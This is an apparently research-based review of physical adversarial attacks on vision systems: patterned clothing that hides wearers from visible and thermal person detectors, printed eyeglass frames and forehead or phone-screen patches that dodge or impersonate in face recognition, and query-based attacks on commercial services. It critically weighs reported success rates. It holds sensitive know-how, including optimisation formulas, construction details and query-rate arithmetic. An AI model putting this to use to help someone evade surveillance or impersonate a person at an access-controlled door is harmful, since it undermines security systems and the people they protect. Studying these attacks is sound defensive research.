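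The average ASR of 86.2% appears to come from digital tests, because the abstract attributes it to experiments "across multiple detectors", which the paper elsewhere describes as digital. Zhou and colleagues' physical result is also 86.2%, but this is a coincidence. In the physical test, the clothes achieved an ASR of over 90% at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This test is weaker evidence than the tests of the 2022 and 2023 clothes because the main text doesn't give the number of wearers or the distances.

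The simulated attack's success rate also fell with distance, from 95.9% at 3 m to 60.8% at 9 m. Some of the success at 9 m isn't due to the adversarial pattern, since the detector also missed 32.2% of people in random camouflage at that distance, compared with 16.8% at 3 m.

The clothes that hid the wearer also produced false detections elsewhere in the picture. Against YOLOv5, they reduced recall to 2.5% and precision to 24.8%, so for every 1,000 people the detector drew about 25 correct boxes and 75 wrong ones. Random camouflage produced about 20 wrong boxes per 1,000 people. A guard might ignore one stray box, but a cluster following someone across the screen would look odd.

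### Why the rankings disagree

Each of these teams reports that its own clothes beat earlier ones, but the scores they give the earlier clothes vary wildly. These are results from simulated tests:

| Who ran the test | Detector | Repeatable texture (2022) | AdvCaT (2023) | The testers' own pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 8.4% | 23.4% | 88.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 80.7% | 40.8% | 94.7% |
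| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 96.9% | 73.6% | 97.5% |

The first two rows use the same detector and the same minimum overlap, yet the repeatable texture's scores differ almost tenfold. Each team has to recreate the older patterns in its own simulator, with a different virtual body, poses and cameras. Li and colleagues trained AdvCaT on one fixed pose and tested it on many. In Zhou and colleagues' tests from above, AdvCaT's score ranged from 21.0% to 58.2% depending on the camera's elevation.

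These comparisons are therefore poor evidence about which clothes work best. But they suggest that a pattern can lose most of its effect under conditions its designers didn't simulate. A fair ranking would need the same people to wear all the clothes in front of the same cameras.

### How much of the body to cover

The size of the patterned area may matter more than how the pattern is designed. Wang and colleagues repeated several older patterns over the whole outfit. This raised the success rate of Thys and colleagues' patch against YOLOv5 from 12.6% to 62.1%, and that of the natural-looking dog patch from 37.7% to 66.7%. Repeating a recent patch called AdvReal raised its success rate from 72.5% to 97.2%, nearly matching the new tiles.

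Li and colleagues tested their pattern on different parts of the body. In simulation, covering only the upper body gave an ASR of 23.26% against their main target. Adding the arms raised it to 47.38%, adding the thighs instead to 56.39%, and adding both to 84.35%. An attacker who wears a T-shirt patterned all over with ordinary jeans would therefore be much less likely to succeed than one whose pattern also covers the arms and thighs.

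When Zhou and colleagues removed the patterned hat, their attack's success rate in physical tests fell from 86.2% to 61.7%. They suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to find people. A matching hat, shirt and trousers should therefore work much better than a shirt alone, though fewer people would wear all three.

### Clothing for thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat radiation instead of visible light, so they can detect people in the dark. A printed pattern has little effect on them because inks of different colours on the same cloth are at about the same temperature and radiate about equally. To change the thermal image, an attacker has to change either the temperature of the surface or how strongly it radiates.

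*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier approaches. Some researchers used small light bulbs, which show up as hot spots. Others used insulating materials such as aerogel, a very light solid full of tiny pores, to keep body heat from reaching the outer surface, so that it looks cooler. Metal films can be as warm as the cloth beneath them but radiate much less heat, so a thermal camera shows them as cold.

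Many systems use a visible and a thermal camera together, and an attacker then has to fool both. One earlier team put transparent heat-reflecting films on top of printed fabric, but these blocked 30% of the light and dulled the print. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by giving each place on the clothes only one job. They divide the shirt and trousers into squares of 25 by 25 mm, and each square is either printed cloth or aluminium film:

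X = p · [r, g, b, t(body)] + (1 − p) · [r(film), g(film), b(film), t(film)]

X holds the square's red, green, blue and thermal values. If p is 1, the optimiser can choose any printed colour, but body heat determines the thermal value. If p is 0, the film determines all four values.

The colours can change gradually, but p has to end up as 0 or 1, and a square's printed colour doesn't matter if the square is film. At each step, the software picks about 70% of the squares at random, fixes them as cloth or film, and adjusts only their colours. For the other 30%, it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts p as a continuous number. When the team optimised the colours and p of every square at once instead, the simulated ASR against separate visible and thermal detectors fell from about 99% to between 46% and 48%.

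Five volunteers took part in the physical tests, in groups of two to four, with some wearing the adversarial clothes and others wearing ordinary or randomly patterned ones. The team filmed them from all angles at 2 to 15 m, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. This gave 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images. The detectors combined the two images in different ways:

| How the detector combines the images | Adversarial clothes | Ordinary clothes |
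|---|---|---|
| Merges the images first | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Merges features partway through | 76.5% | 19.6% |
| Merges the final detections | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| Separate detector, visible image only | 61.2% | 9.4% |
| Separate detector, thermal image only | 64.4% | 11.6% |

In physical tests, the detectors missed an average of 71.0% of people wearing the adversarial clothes, compared with 99.6% in simulation. They also missed 14.2% of people in ordinary clothes, so the adversarial clothes raised the miss rate by roughly 57 percentage points. The physical tests used a lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, but they covered a range of distances and times of day, which makes them more realistic than most.

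The last two rows matter most to an operator who runs separate detectors and raises an alarm if either one finds a person. The wearer then has to fool both, which can happen in at most 61.2% of image pairs. If the two detectors' misses were independent, it would happen in about 39%.

Clothes designed for the merging detectors had simulated success rates of 1% or less against YOLOv11, the separate visible and thermal detector. A pattern trained on all the detector types together had success rates of at least 96.2% against each of them, and 76.4% to 99.0% against four other detectors that it hadn't been trained on.

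The clothes use ordinary printable fabric and aluminium film 0.1 mm thick, both of which are cheap, but the labour is more expensive. The printer marks an X on each square that needs film, and a tailor then sticks the film on. A square metre of cloth contains 1,600 squares, so even if only a fifth of them needed film, the tailor would have to cover 320.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how comfortable the clothes are. Metal film doesn't let sweat through, and it would probably stiffen the cloth and crease or peel with wear. Aerogel insulation would keep heat in, which might be welcome in winter but not in summer. Bulbs are awkward to wear and need a power supply. Body heat is also a problem for any insulating garment because it may slowly warm the outer surface, and a test lasting a few minutes might not reveal this.

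### What it costs to look natural

In AdvCaT, a setting called λ controls how far the optimiser can override the random choices that give each pixel its colour. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the attack becomes stronger but the pattern looks less like camouflage. The team chose 0.7 as a compromise.

Colour choice seems to matter less. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures* reports simulated success rates above 97% against Faster R-CNN for every colour combination tested. An attacker could therefore pick colours that suit the place and season, at least against that detector.

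The AdvCaT paper is also the only one of these clothing papers that asked people how its clothing looked. The team showed 93 people pictures of the same virtual T-shirt in eight patterns and asked them to rate how natural each looked from 1 to 7. The AdvCaT camouflage scored 4.89, significantly higher than five other adversarial patterns. Two ordinary patterns scored 5.05 and 6.08.

This is good evidence that AdvCaT looks more natural than the earlier patterns, but weaker evidence of whether a wearer would stand out. The participants saw a T-shirt on a screen, whereas the clothes that hid the actors also included matching trousers. Full camouflage might also be more noticeable in a bank than at a music festival.

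Li and colleagues assess their patterns' appearance only by showing examples. Their diffusion model has a guidance setting that keeps images close to a written prompt, such as "dog" or "horse". They turned it off for the main results because the natural-looking patterns were weaker attacks and took longer to optimise. With guidance on, the pattern still transferred better than Guesmi and colleagues' patch to three of the five detectors that Li and colleagues discuss.

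Zhou and colleagues start from photographs of real Southeast Asian-style clothes and reduce each to six printable colours. They describe the results as realistic, and Wang and colleagues call their tiles natural-looking, but neither team had anyone rate them. The lack of ratings matters particularly for *AdvTiles* because its simulated success rate is less than a percentage point above those of two older patterns repeated over the same clothes, so its main advantage would have to be its appearance.

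The visible-thermal clothes are probably the most conspicuous, with large coloured squares and patches of bare metal. Bystanders may not see them clearly in the dark, but the thermal camera will still record warm and cold squares in the shape of a person, and a guard watching the image could recognise the shape at once.

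## Eyeglass frames and sunglasses against face recognition

Glasses avoid most of the problems that cloth causes because they are rigid and sit in nearly the same place on every face. People also wear them everywhere without arousing suspicion, but glasses have little area for an adversarial pattern.

Patterned frames and sunglasses are different attacks. A patterned frame leaves the eyes visible and adds colours that push the recogniser towards a wrong answer, such as a match with someone the attacker has chosen. Dark lenses only cover the eyes, so they may help the wearer avoid recognition but can't produce a match with a particular person.

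### Paper frames in a windowless room

For their 2016 experiments, Sharif and colleagues printed each pattern on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, cut it out and stuck it to the front of a real pair of glasses. Each print cost about $0.22, and computing the pattern took up to 4.4 hours on a MacBook Pro. The thick-rimmed frames covered about 6.5% of the face image.

Three of the paper's authors, Lujo Bauer, Sruti Bhagavatula and Mahmood Sharif, wore the frames in a room without exterior windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The team had full access to both recognisers, one of which could name 10 people and the other 143. Both knew all three wearers and identified them correctly in every photograph without the frames. These are the shares of images in which each attack succeeded:

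| Recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Chosen target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
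| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Everyone managed to dodge recognition, but Sharif could dodge the 10-person recogniser only with more noticeable frames that covered 10% of the image. With the normal frames, it identified him in every image. The team suspects that this recogniser associated glasses with him, because he was the only one of the ten people it could recognise who wore them.

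Success at impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of attacker and target. Four of the six attempts worked in at least 87% of images, and the other two worked in about one image in six. Sharif and colleagues suggest that one in six may be enough against a system that allows unlimited tries. But the success rate for both of those attempts fell to 0% once the recogniser required a minimum probability, as a system controlling access to a door normally would.

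The thresholds were realistic. For the 10-person recogniser, a minimum probability of 0.85 accepted 92.31% of genuine images and no false ones. For the larger recogniser, a minimum of 0.90 accepted 92.01% of genuine images, with a false acceptance rate of 0.004. Raising that threshold until there were no false acceptances would have cut the share of genuine images accepted to 41.42%, so the operator couldn't simply make the system stricter.

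These tests had no control in which the wearers put on the same frames with an ordinary pattern. In digital tests for a 2019 follow-up, Sharif and colleagues pasted ordinary frame designs onto photographs. A similar 143-person recogniser then got the person wrong 26.87% of the time, and a 10-person one 7.81% of the time. Some of the dodging in 2016 may therefore have come from wearing any bright frames. This can't explain the impersonation results, because ordinary designs produced a match with a randomly chosen target less than 1% of the time.

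### Attacking a commercial service through its answers

The team also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. They uploaded the training photographs of the same ten people, and the service trained a recogniser that they could query but not inspect. For each image, it returned the three most likely names and their confidence scores.

Without gradients, the team used particle swarm optimisation. The software starts with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, pastes each onto the attacker's photograph and submits the results. It then changes each pair's colours, moving them towards the best version of that pair so far and the best pair found by the whole swarm. The quantity to minimise is

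f = rank of target × (top score / target's score)

If the target comes third with a score of 20 and the top name has 60, f is 3 × 60/20 = 9. A successful impersonation gives 1. If the target isn't among the three names, f is fixed at 50, which gives the swarm no direction to move in. The software then first tries to impersonate someone who is on the list, because this might bring the real target into the top three.

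The team tried four pairs of attacker and target, three times each, and every attempt succeeded. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, well below the 50,000 free queries the service allowed each month, so that limit gave no protection. Dodging was even easier, with randomly coloured glasses working immediately on several photographs.

However, the team never printed these glasses. Each attack only had to work on one image file, and the search didn't test whether the pattern would still work after a change of pose or with printing errors. The result shows that an attacker can find a pattern using only a service's outputs, but it isn't evidence that someone could fool Face++ by wearing the glasses in front of a camera.

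### Frames learned from real designs

The 2016 frames looked odd, and the team couldn't define mathematically what normal glasses look like, so in the follow-up Sharif and colleagues trained an image generator on real designs. They downloaded 26,520 pictures from searches for eyeglasses, filtered them down to 8,340 clean ones, and transferred the colours and textures onto frames of one fixed shape. They also replaced any colours their printer couldn't produce.

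The generator turns a list of 25 numbers into a picture of frames. After it had learned to draw realistic ones, the team trained it further to fool the recogniser as well. Each update combined two gradients:

d = κ · d(realism) + (1 − κ) · d(attack)

The software first scaled the two gradients to the same length so that neither would dominate by accident. The team set κ to 0.25, which gives the attack three times as much weight as realism. They trained for at most one pass through the data because longer training produced conspicuous frames. They then sampled 48 designs from the generator and printed the most effective one.

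The same three people wore the frames, although the papers label them differently (subject A is Bauer in the first and Sharif in the second). This time the team filmed them moving their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle. The team attacked four recognisers: 10-person and 143-person versions of VGG, the design used in 2016, and of OpenFace, a much smaller network meant for phones and similar devices.

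Dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonation in about 70%, compared with 31%. Averaging each wearer's results over the four recognisers gives a more uneven picture:

| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, new method | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
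| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |

Nearly all of the improvement in dodging came from Sharif, the person who had needed larger frames in 2016. For the other two, the old method already worked about 95% of the time. His case also casts doubt on the earlier explanation that the recogniser associated glasses with him. The team trained the new recognisers on photographs of everyone with glasses added, alongside the originals, yet the old method still failed on him.

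The impersonation figures overstate the attack's success. When a target proved too difficult, usually because the generated colours were too extreme to print well, the team randomly picked another. They tried 22 targets to get 12 results. Counting the 10 abandoned targets as complete failures lowers the average to 37%. Keeping only the final 12 targets but requiring the recogniser's usual minimum probability also gives 37%. The team probably tested the old method only on the final targets, which would have put it at a further disadvantage because they had kept those targets after the new method could handle them.

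Even so, the new method beat the old one on impersonation for all three wearers. In 8 of the 12 final attempts, the recogniser accepted the wearer as the target with high confidence in more than 20% of frames. That would be enough for an intruder who can stand in front of a camera for a few seconds.

### Turning the head and changing the light

To measure the effect of head pose, Sharif and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the images from their physical tests. It estimates how each factor changes the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80%, for example, means odds of 4. For the VGG recognisers, each degree that the wearer turned left or right multiplied the odds by 0.94, and so did each degree of tilt up or down:

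odds(θ) = odds(0) × 0.94^θ

Turning 10 degrees multiplies the attack's odds of success by about 0.54. If the attack succeeds in 97% of frames when the wearer faces the camera, the turn reduces the odds from about 32 to about 17, and the success rate falls to 95%. If it succeeds in only 50% of frames, the odds fall from 1 to 0.54 and the success rate to 35%. A small turn therefore barely affects reliable dodging but can make a weak impersonation much less likely to succeed.

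Against the OpenFace recognisers, by contrast, each degree of tilt up or down multiplied the odds of success by about 1.12, so a 10-degree tilt roughly tripled them. The reason isn't clear. The model can't predict success at large angles, because the wearers' head positions typically spanned only 13 degrees vertically and 17 degrees horizontally. A camera mounted high on a wall or to one side would often see faces at angles outside that range.

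In a separate test, the wearers kept their heads still while the team used a lamp and a dimmer to change the brightness from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. The team had measured how the printed colours changed with the light and included this in the training. Dodging succeeded 96% of the time on average and impersonation 61%, not far from the results under constant light.

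Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40% when the team left out the lighting model. The result comes from one wearer and four recognisers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop is consistent with the earlier results with printed patches.

Neither paper varied the distance to the camera or tested the frames in daylight. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that street surveillance would be harder, since the wearer can't control the light or the distance. Their test conditions were closer to an office entrance, where people stop and look straight at the camera.

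### Other recognisers and other wearers

Frames often fooled recognisers that they weren't designed for, but more so in one direction. The team took the video frames in which dodging had worked and ran them through a recogniser of the other design:

| Frames made against | Tested on | Dodging on image files | Dodging with printed frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63.33% | 43.84% |
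| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88.33% | 51.78% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10.00% | 27.77% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 11.67% | 19.86% |

OpenFace was easier to confuse in general. Ordinary frame designs pasted onto photographs caused errors 14% of the time for the 10-person version and 22% for the larger one, compared with 3% and 5% for VGG. The larger OpenFace recogniser was wrong about 14% of the time even without glasses. Some of the apparent transfer to OpenFace is therefore its normal error rate, though the transfer rates of 44% to 52% are well above that.

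Computing a pattern for each wearer takes photographs and time, so the team also looked for frames that would work for strangers. Training one generator on many people produced frames that no longer looked like glasses, so they sorted the people into groups of ten similar faces and trained a generator for each group. With 100 people in training, a set of ten designs let 92% of the people not used in training dodge the 143-person VGG recogniser and 94% dodge the OpenFace one. With only five people in training, five designs still worked for more than half.

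Those figures overstate how practical the attack is. A person counts as a success if any of the ten designs works for them, so someone buying a pair would need to know which one to choose. The team also picked the best ten designs using the test photographs, and didn't print any of these frames.

The follow-up also tested an attack detector, a small network that examines the recogniser's internal signals and estimates whether the image is adversarial. The detector made no mistakes on people it hadn't seen. The team then trained the frames to fool the detector and the VGG recognisers together. Dodging still succeeded in every digital attempt, and impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts against the smaller recogniser and 90% against the larger. An outsider wouldn't know exactly how the detector worked, as these attackers did, but its failure against a targeted attack still makes it weak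 protection.

### Whether people notice the frames

Sharif and colleagues asked 301 people in the US to judge whether frame designs were real or made by an algorithm. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 adversarial ones, all in the same shape. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 47% of the adversarial designs from the generator. For the 2016 method, they judged 31% of the frames designed for image files and 34% of those designed for printing to be real.

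The generator's frames were much more convincing than the old ones, but people could still tell them from real designs more often than chance would explain. Frames looked less realistic when the attack had to achieve more. Participants judged 52% of the digital designs to be real when they were made for one person evading recognition, but only 38% when they were made for many wearers. The share judged real also fell from 49% to 43% when the frames had to fool the attack detector as well. However, an attacker can choose the most convincing of many designs. The top 14% of the printable ones passed as real at least 60% of the time, as did the top half of the real designs.

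It is hard to say how this would apply to someone wearing the glasses in a queue. The participants knew that an algorithm had made some of the designs, so they were looking for something wrong, which most passers-by aren't. But they saw flat drawings, whereas the wearers in the physical tests had printed paper stuck to the front of a 3D-printed frame, which a guard a metre away might well notice.

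### Recognisers that compare embeddings

All of the recognisers in these physical tests chose from a fixed list of names. Most current systems instead compare the face's embedding f(x) with stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

s(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. *Face De-Identification* identifies ArcFace as the recogniser of this kind that researchers attack most often. A newer one, AdaFace, accounts for image quality during training.

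VGG and OpenFace also produce embeddings, but Sharif and colleagues added a small classifier that converts them into probabilities for 10 or 143 people. These probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the wearer's probability raises the total for the others. Without a threshold, the classifier always returns a name, however poor the match.

Suppose a pair of glasses lowers the wearer's similarity to their own stored photograph from 0.70 to 0.30 and raises their similarity to a chosen target from 0.05 to 0.32. A recogniser that picks the best match from a short list returns the target, so both dodging and impersonation succeed. A door lock that requires a similarity of 0.40 stays shut, so the wearer has dodged recognition but hasn't impersonated anyone. In a police search with no threshold, both names may appear near the top of the list, and an officer comparing the photographs could still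 pick out the wearer.

An embedding recogniser also learns from far more people. The classifiers in the eyeglass experiments used about 40 photographs of each person, while WebFace4M, a common training set for newer recognisers, has four million photographs of 200,000 people. Attacks that fooled the small classifiers may not work against embedding recognisers.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the 2016 eyeglass frames were ineffective against state-of-the-art recognisers. They cite AdvHat, an attack on ArcFace that uses a sticker on a hat. The finding covers only the 2016 method, so it doesn't establish how well the frames from the follow-up, or frames computed directly against ArcFace, would work.

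### Later work on eyewear

Wang and colleagues describe several attempts to improve on the original frames. Singh and co-workers combined patterned glasses with faint changes to the rest of the face, which are practical only on image files. They also used several recognisers at once to help the attack work on unknown ones. In a separate paper, they gradually increased the range of brightness during training so that the glasses would work in different lighting. Cai and co-workers, like Sharif's team, used an image generator.

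Cohen and co-workers adapted printed glasses to near-infrared cameras, which light the face with radiation just beyond visible red and so work in the dark. This is difficult because two inks that look completely different to the eye can look almost the same to such a camera. According to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), the glasses work because their printed colours, as the infrared camera records them, stay close to the simulated ones. The 2025 paper's own attack replaces the glasses with a patch of transparent, infrared-absorbing ink that people nearby can't see.

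Research has generally moved from eyeglasses to larger objects. *Face De-Identification* covers only two eyeglass attacks, both by Sharif's team, before turning to stickers, masks and printed 3D faces. It also notes a lack of studies on how well physical attacks work across different systems and thresholds, which someone would need to know before relying on a pair of glasses.

The best recent physical test on embedding recognisers used face paint. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary users can't easily make good copies of adversarial glasses. It instead proposes simple stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on. The team photographed 20 people in five poses and tested ten recognisers on whether two photographs showed the same person. Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the most effective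 pattern.

The average combines very different results for old and new recognisers. With the best pattern, accuracy was 55.3% and 48.7% for two versions of FaceNet, the design that OpenFace is based on. It stayed at 95.0% for the largest conventional network and between 90.7% and 94.4% for three transformer-based ones. Simulation greatly overestimated the attack's effect, predicting an average accuracy of 26.2% for the same pattern.

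This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use patterned frames, since paint across the face covers much more than 6.5% of it. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted one pattern for every face, and the optimiser could change only its colours, angle and stripe width. Frames computed for one person against one known recogniser might work better.

Wearing normal glasses didn't help people avoid recognition either. In the same study, recognition accuracy averaged 1.88 percentage points higher when participants kept their own glasses on. The effect appeared for every recogniser except the two FaceNets. Perhaps the frames covered some of the paint, or gave the recogniser something familiar to match.

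### What ordinary sunglasses do

Someone who wants to avoid recognition could skip all this and put on sunglasses. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, measured how much that helps against ArcFace and AdaFace. They used an app to add dark glasses to good-quality frontal photographs of 575 women and 575 men, then searched for each person among older photographs without sunglasses. These are the shares of searches in which the best match was the wrong person:

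| Change to the search photograph | AdaFace, women | AdaFace, men | ArcFace, women | ArcFace, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.52% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low resolution | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.52% | 1.57% | 3.65% | 0.87% |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.30% | 0.87% | 3.65% | 0.70% |

Sunglasses had almost no effect on recognition in sharp photographs. The 0.52% figure represents three of 575 women. Covering the eyes leaves enough of the face visible for a modern recogniser to find the right person in a small collection.

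The similarity scores changed much more than the rankings did. Tian and colleagues measure the change with d-prime, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

With AdaFace, sunglasses lowered people's similarity to their own stored photographs by a d′ of 2.67 for women and 2.83 for men, a very large change. Their highest similarity to anyone else shifted by only 0.30 and 0.44, so sunglasses don't make people look much more like others to the software. In a small collection, the right person still ranks first. A system with a strict threshold might report no match, but the study didn't test one.

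The test may understate how well sunglasses work in practice. Each person had about 11 stored photographs on average, which gave the recogniser many chances to find a good match, and a police database would contain far more strangers who might score higher. Real sunglasses, tested on a separate set of photographs, also reduced similarity more than the added ones did, possibly because of reflections on the lenses.

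*An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) also found a modest effect. Dark glasses, masks or both reduced ArcFace's accuracy on computer-generated faces from 95.6% to 91.4%, and FaceNet's from 73.1% to 68.2%. Since some of those faces wore masks, the effect of glasses alone is probably smaller.

Sunglasses are much more effective against face recognition when image quality is poor. In Tian and colleagues' tests, blur and low resolution had little or no effect by themselves, but combining either with sunglasses produced errors in up to 4.5% of searches for women. Printed frames probably become less effective in poor images, because blur hides the colours their pattern depends on, whereas a dark lens stays dark. The low-resolution images were only 37 pixels across, so frames covering 6.5% of the image would have about 90 pixels in which to show their pattern.

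Face recognisers struggle with sunglasses partly because few of their training photographs show people wearing them. Tian and colleagues estimate the share at under 4% in the WebFace4M dataset. When they trained recognisers on a smaller set and raised the share from zero to 23%, the error rate on faces in sunglasses fell by 43% for women and to zero for men. Computer-generated photographs of people in sunglasses reduced the women's error rate further, by 57%.

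An operator who can't retrain the recogniser can instead add sunglasses to the stored photographs, which recovered 28% to 38% of the lost accuracy. Neither fix requires knowing which sunglasses the person will wear.

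## Unknown models, deployed cameras and garments on sale

Most of the attackers described so far had full access to the model they wanted to fool. Someone walking past a shop camera usually doesn't know who made its software. Without that access, an attacker can design a pattern against a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target, compute one pattern against several models at once, or query the target repeatedly.

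### What each route needs

Transfer needs the least preparation. The attacker downloads a substitute model and has no contact with the real one, so the operator can't block the attempt. But the attacker gets no feedback, and a poor choice of substitute can ruin the attack. Wu and colleagues' Faster R-CNN patches, for example, worked much less well on YOLO than their YOLO patches did on Faster R-CNN. An operator can make that choice harder by not naming the product. At Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin where police have installed cameras that analyse behaviour, the manufacturer is secret, according to the artist Simon Weckert in *Digital Camouflage* (2026).

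An attacker who doesn't know exactly which model a camera runs can compute one pattern against several models. This takes more computing time, and the pattern is usually weaker against each model than one made for that model alone. The method helps most when the camera's model resembles at least one in the set, which may not be the case if it is unusual or heavily modified.

An attacker can query only a system that accepts images and returns something informative, preferably a score. Sharif and colleagues queried Face++, whose monthly allowance was far larger than they needed. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, list the speed limits of several commercial services and argue that they make large numbers of queries burdensome. Microsoft's free tier allows 20 requests a minute, and its paid tiers allow 10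 a second by default. At those rates, 10,000 queries would take a little over eight hours on the free tier or about 17 minutes on a paid one, so the limits slow attackers down but don't stop them.

A real installation restricts an attacker much more than an online service does. A street camera gives passers-by no score. A door lock reveals only whether it opened, and the attacker has to stand in front of it with a new print each time. At ten seconds per attempt, 10,000 attempts would take about 28 hours, and the lock would probably raise an alarm long before that. The attack is easier if the attacker knows the product and can buy one to test at home.

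### A patch on the forehead

Kaznacheev and colleagues combined queries with transfer. They built a patch from soft grey blobs, using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned, and tried it on FaceNet, which they hadn't used to build it. The patch is a symmetrical rectangle worn on the forehead, and the same pattern is meant to work for every wearer.

They first pasted it onto photographs from a public collection. These are the shares of photograph pairs in which the similarity fell below the recogniser's threshold, so that it no longer accepted the two as the same person:

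| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle with no computed pattern | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Blob patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The pattern clearly matters against ArcFace, where neither control had much effect. The 86.4% is weaker evidence of transfer to FaceNet than it appears, because an unoptimised image of part of a stranger's forehead had most of the same effect.

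Ten people then wore a printed copy and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and in daylight, moving their heads within a 15-degree range. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, depending on the lighting and which collection of strangers the software searched. The paper gives no results for the same people without the patch or with a plain one, so we can't tell how many of these errors the pattern caused. Its list of limitations describes the conditions as indoor, which doesn't fit the outdoor results.

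FaceNet is an easy target by current standards, and transformer-based recognisers resisted Borsukiewicz and colleagues' face paint much better. Kaznacheev and colleagues didn't test any transformer-based or commercial recogniser, so their result doesn't show that the patch would work on a modern installation.

The patch, a printed grey rectangle on the forehead, would also be hard to wear unnoticed. Kaznacheev and colleagues describe the forehead as a common place for sensors or decoration, but they didn't ask anyone what they thought of the patch. It could be smaller, since trimming the top made little difference in digital tests, but removing the strip just above the eyebrows almost eliminated the effect.

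### A phone screen in front of a commercial camera

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face-recognition camera, which few others have done. The camera provided no gradients and allowed few queries, so they computed each patch against three other recognisers (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace) and relied on the patches transferring to the camera. They also displayed the patches on a phone screen instead of paper, which avoids the colour errors of printing and lets the user change the pattern at any time.

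Five volunteers held the phone near their mouths. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% of trials with the basic patch and 56% with a smoother version. With three earlier kinds of patch, shown on the same sort of screen, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials. At least one of the earlier patches was designed for a fabric mask that covers much more of the face, so the comparison favours the new patches.

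The protocol of five people, five patches each and five trials per patch implies 125 trials per method, but every reported rate is a multiple of 4%, which would fit 25 results per method better. If there were only 25, the difference between 48% and 56% could easily be chance, although the gap between the new patches and the old ones would still be suggestive. Leonenkova and colleagues say that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent the person from being correctly detected, but they don't give success rates for these controls.

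The results on Face++ were weaker. The new patches lowered the similarity between a volunteer's altered and unaltered images to 0.755 and 0.777, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier patches. The paper doesn't say whether any of these scores would count as a failed match.

This is still useful evidence that a patch can transfer to a closed product, though it comes from one camera model. The attack's practical use is more limited, because dodging recognition at a locked door only keeps the wearer out. Dodging would help someone trying to pass a camera that checks for wanted people more, but they would have to walk up to it with a lit screen over their mouth, facing outwards.

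### From one frame to many

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested physical disguises on people and concluded that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition. One difference is that a live camera takes many pictures of the same person, so a disguise that fools it once may not get the wearer past it.

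If an attack succeeds in a share p of frames, and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of evading all n frames is

P = pⁿ

Xu and colleagues' T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames. If frames are independent, the chance of it hiding the wearer in ten frames in a row is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The forehead patch fooled FaceNet in 96% of frames in one of its outdoor tests, so its chance of succeeding in ten in a row is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66.5%. Ten frames last only a third of a second at 30 frames per second. To have an even chance of succeeding in every frame for ten seconds, an attack would need to work in 99.8% of frames.

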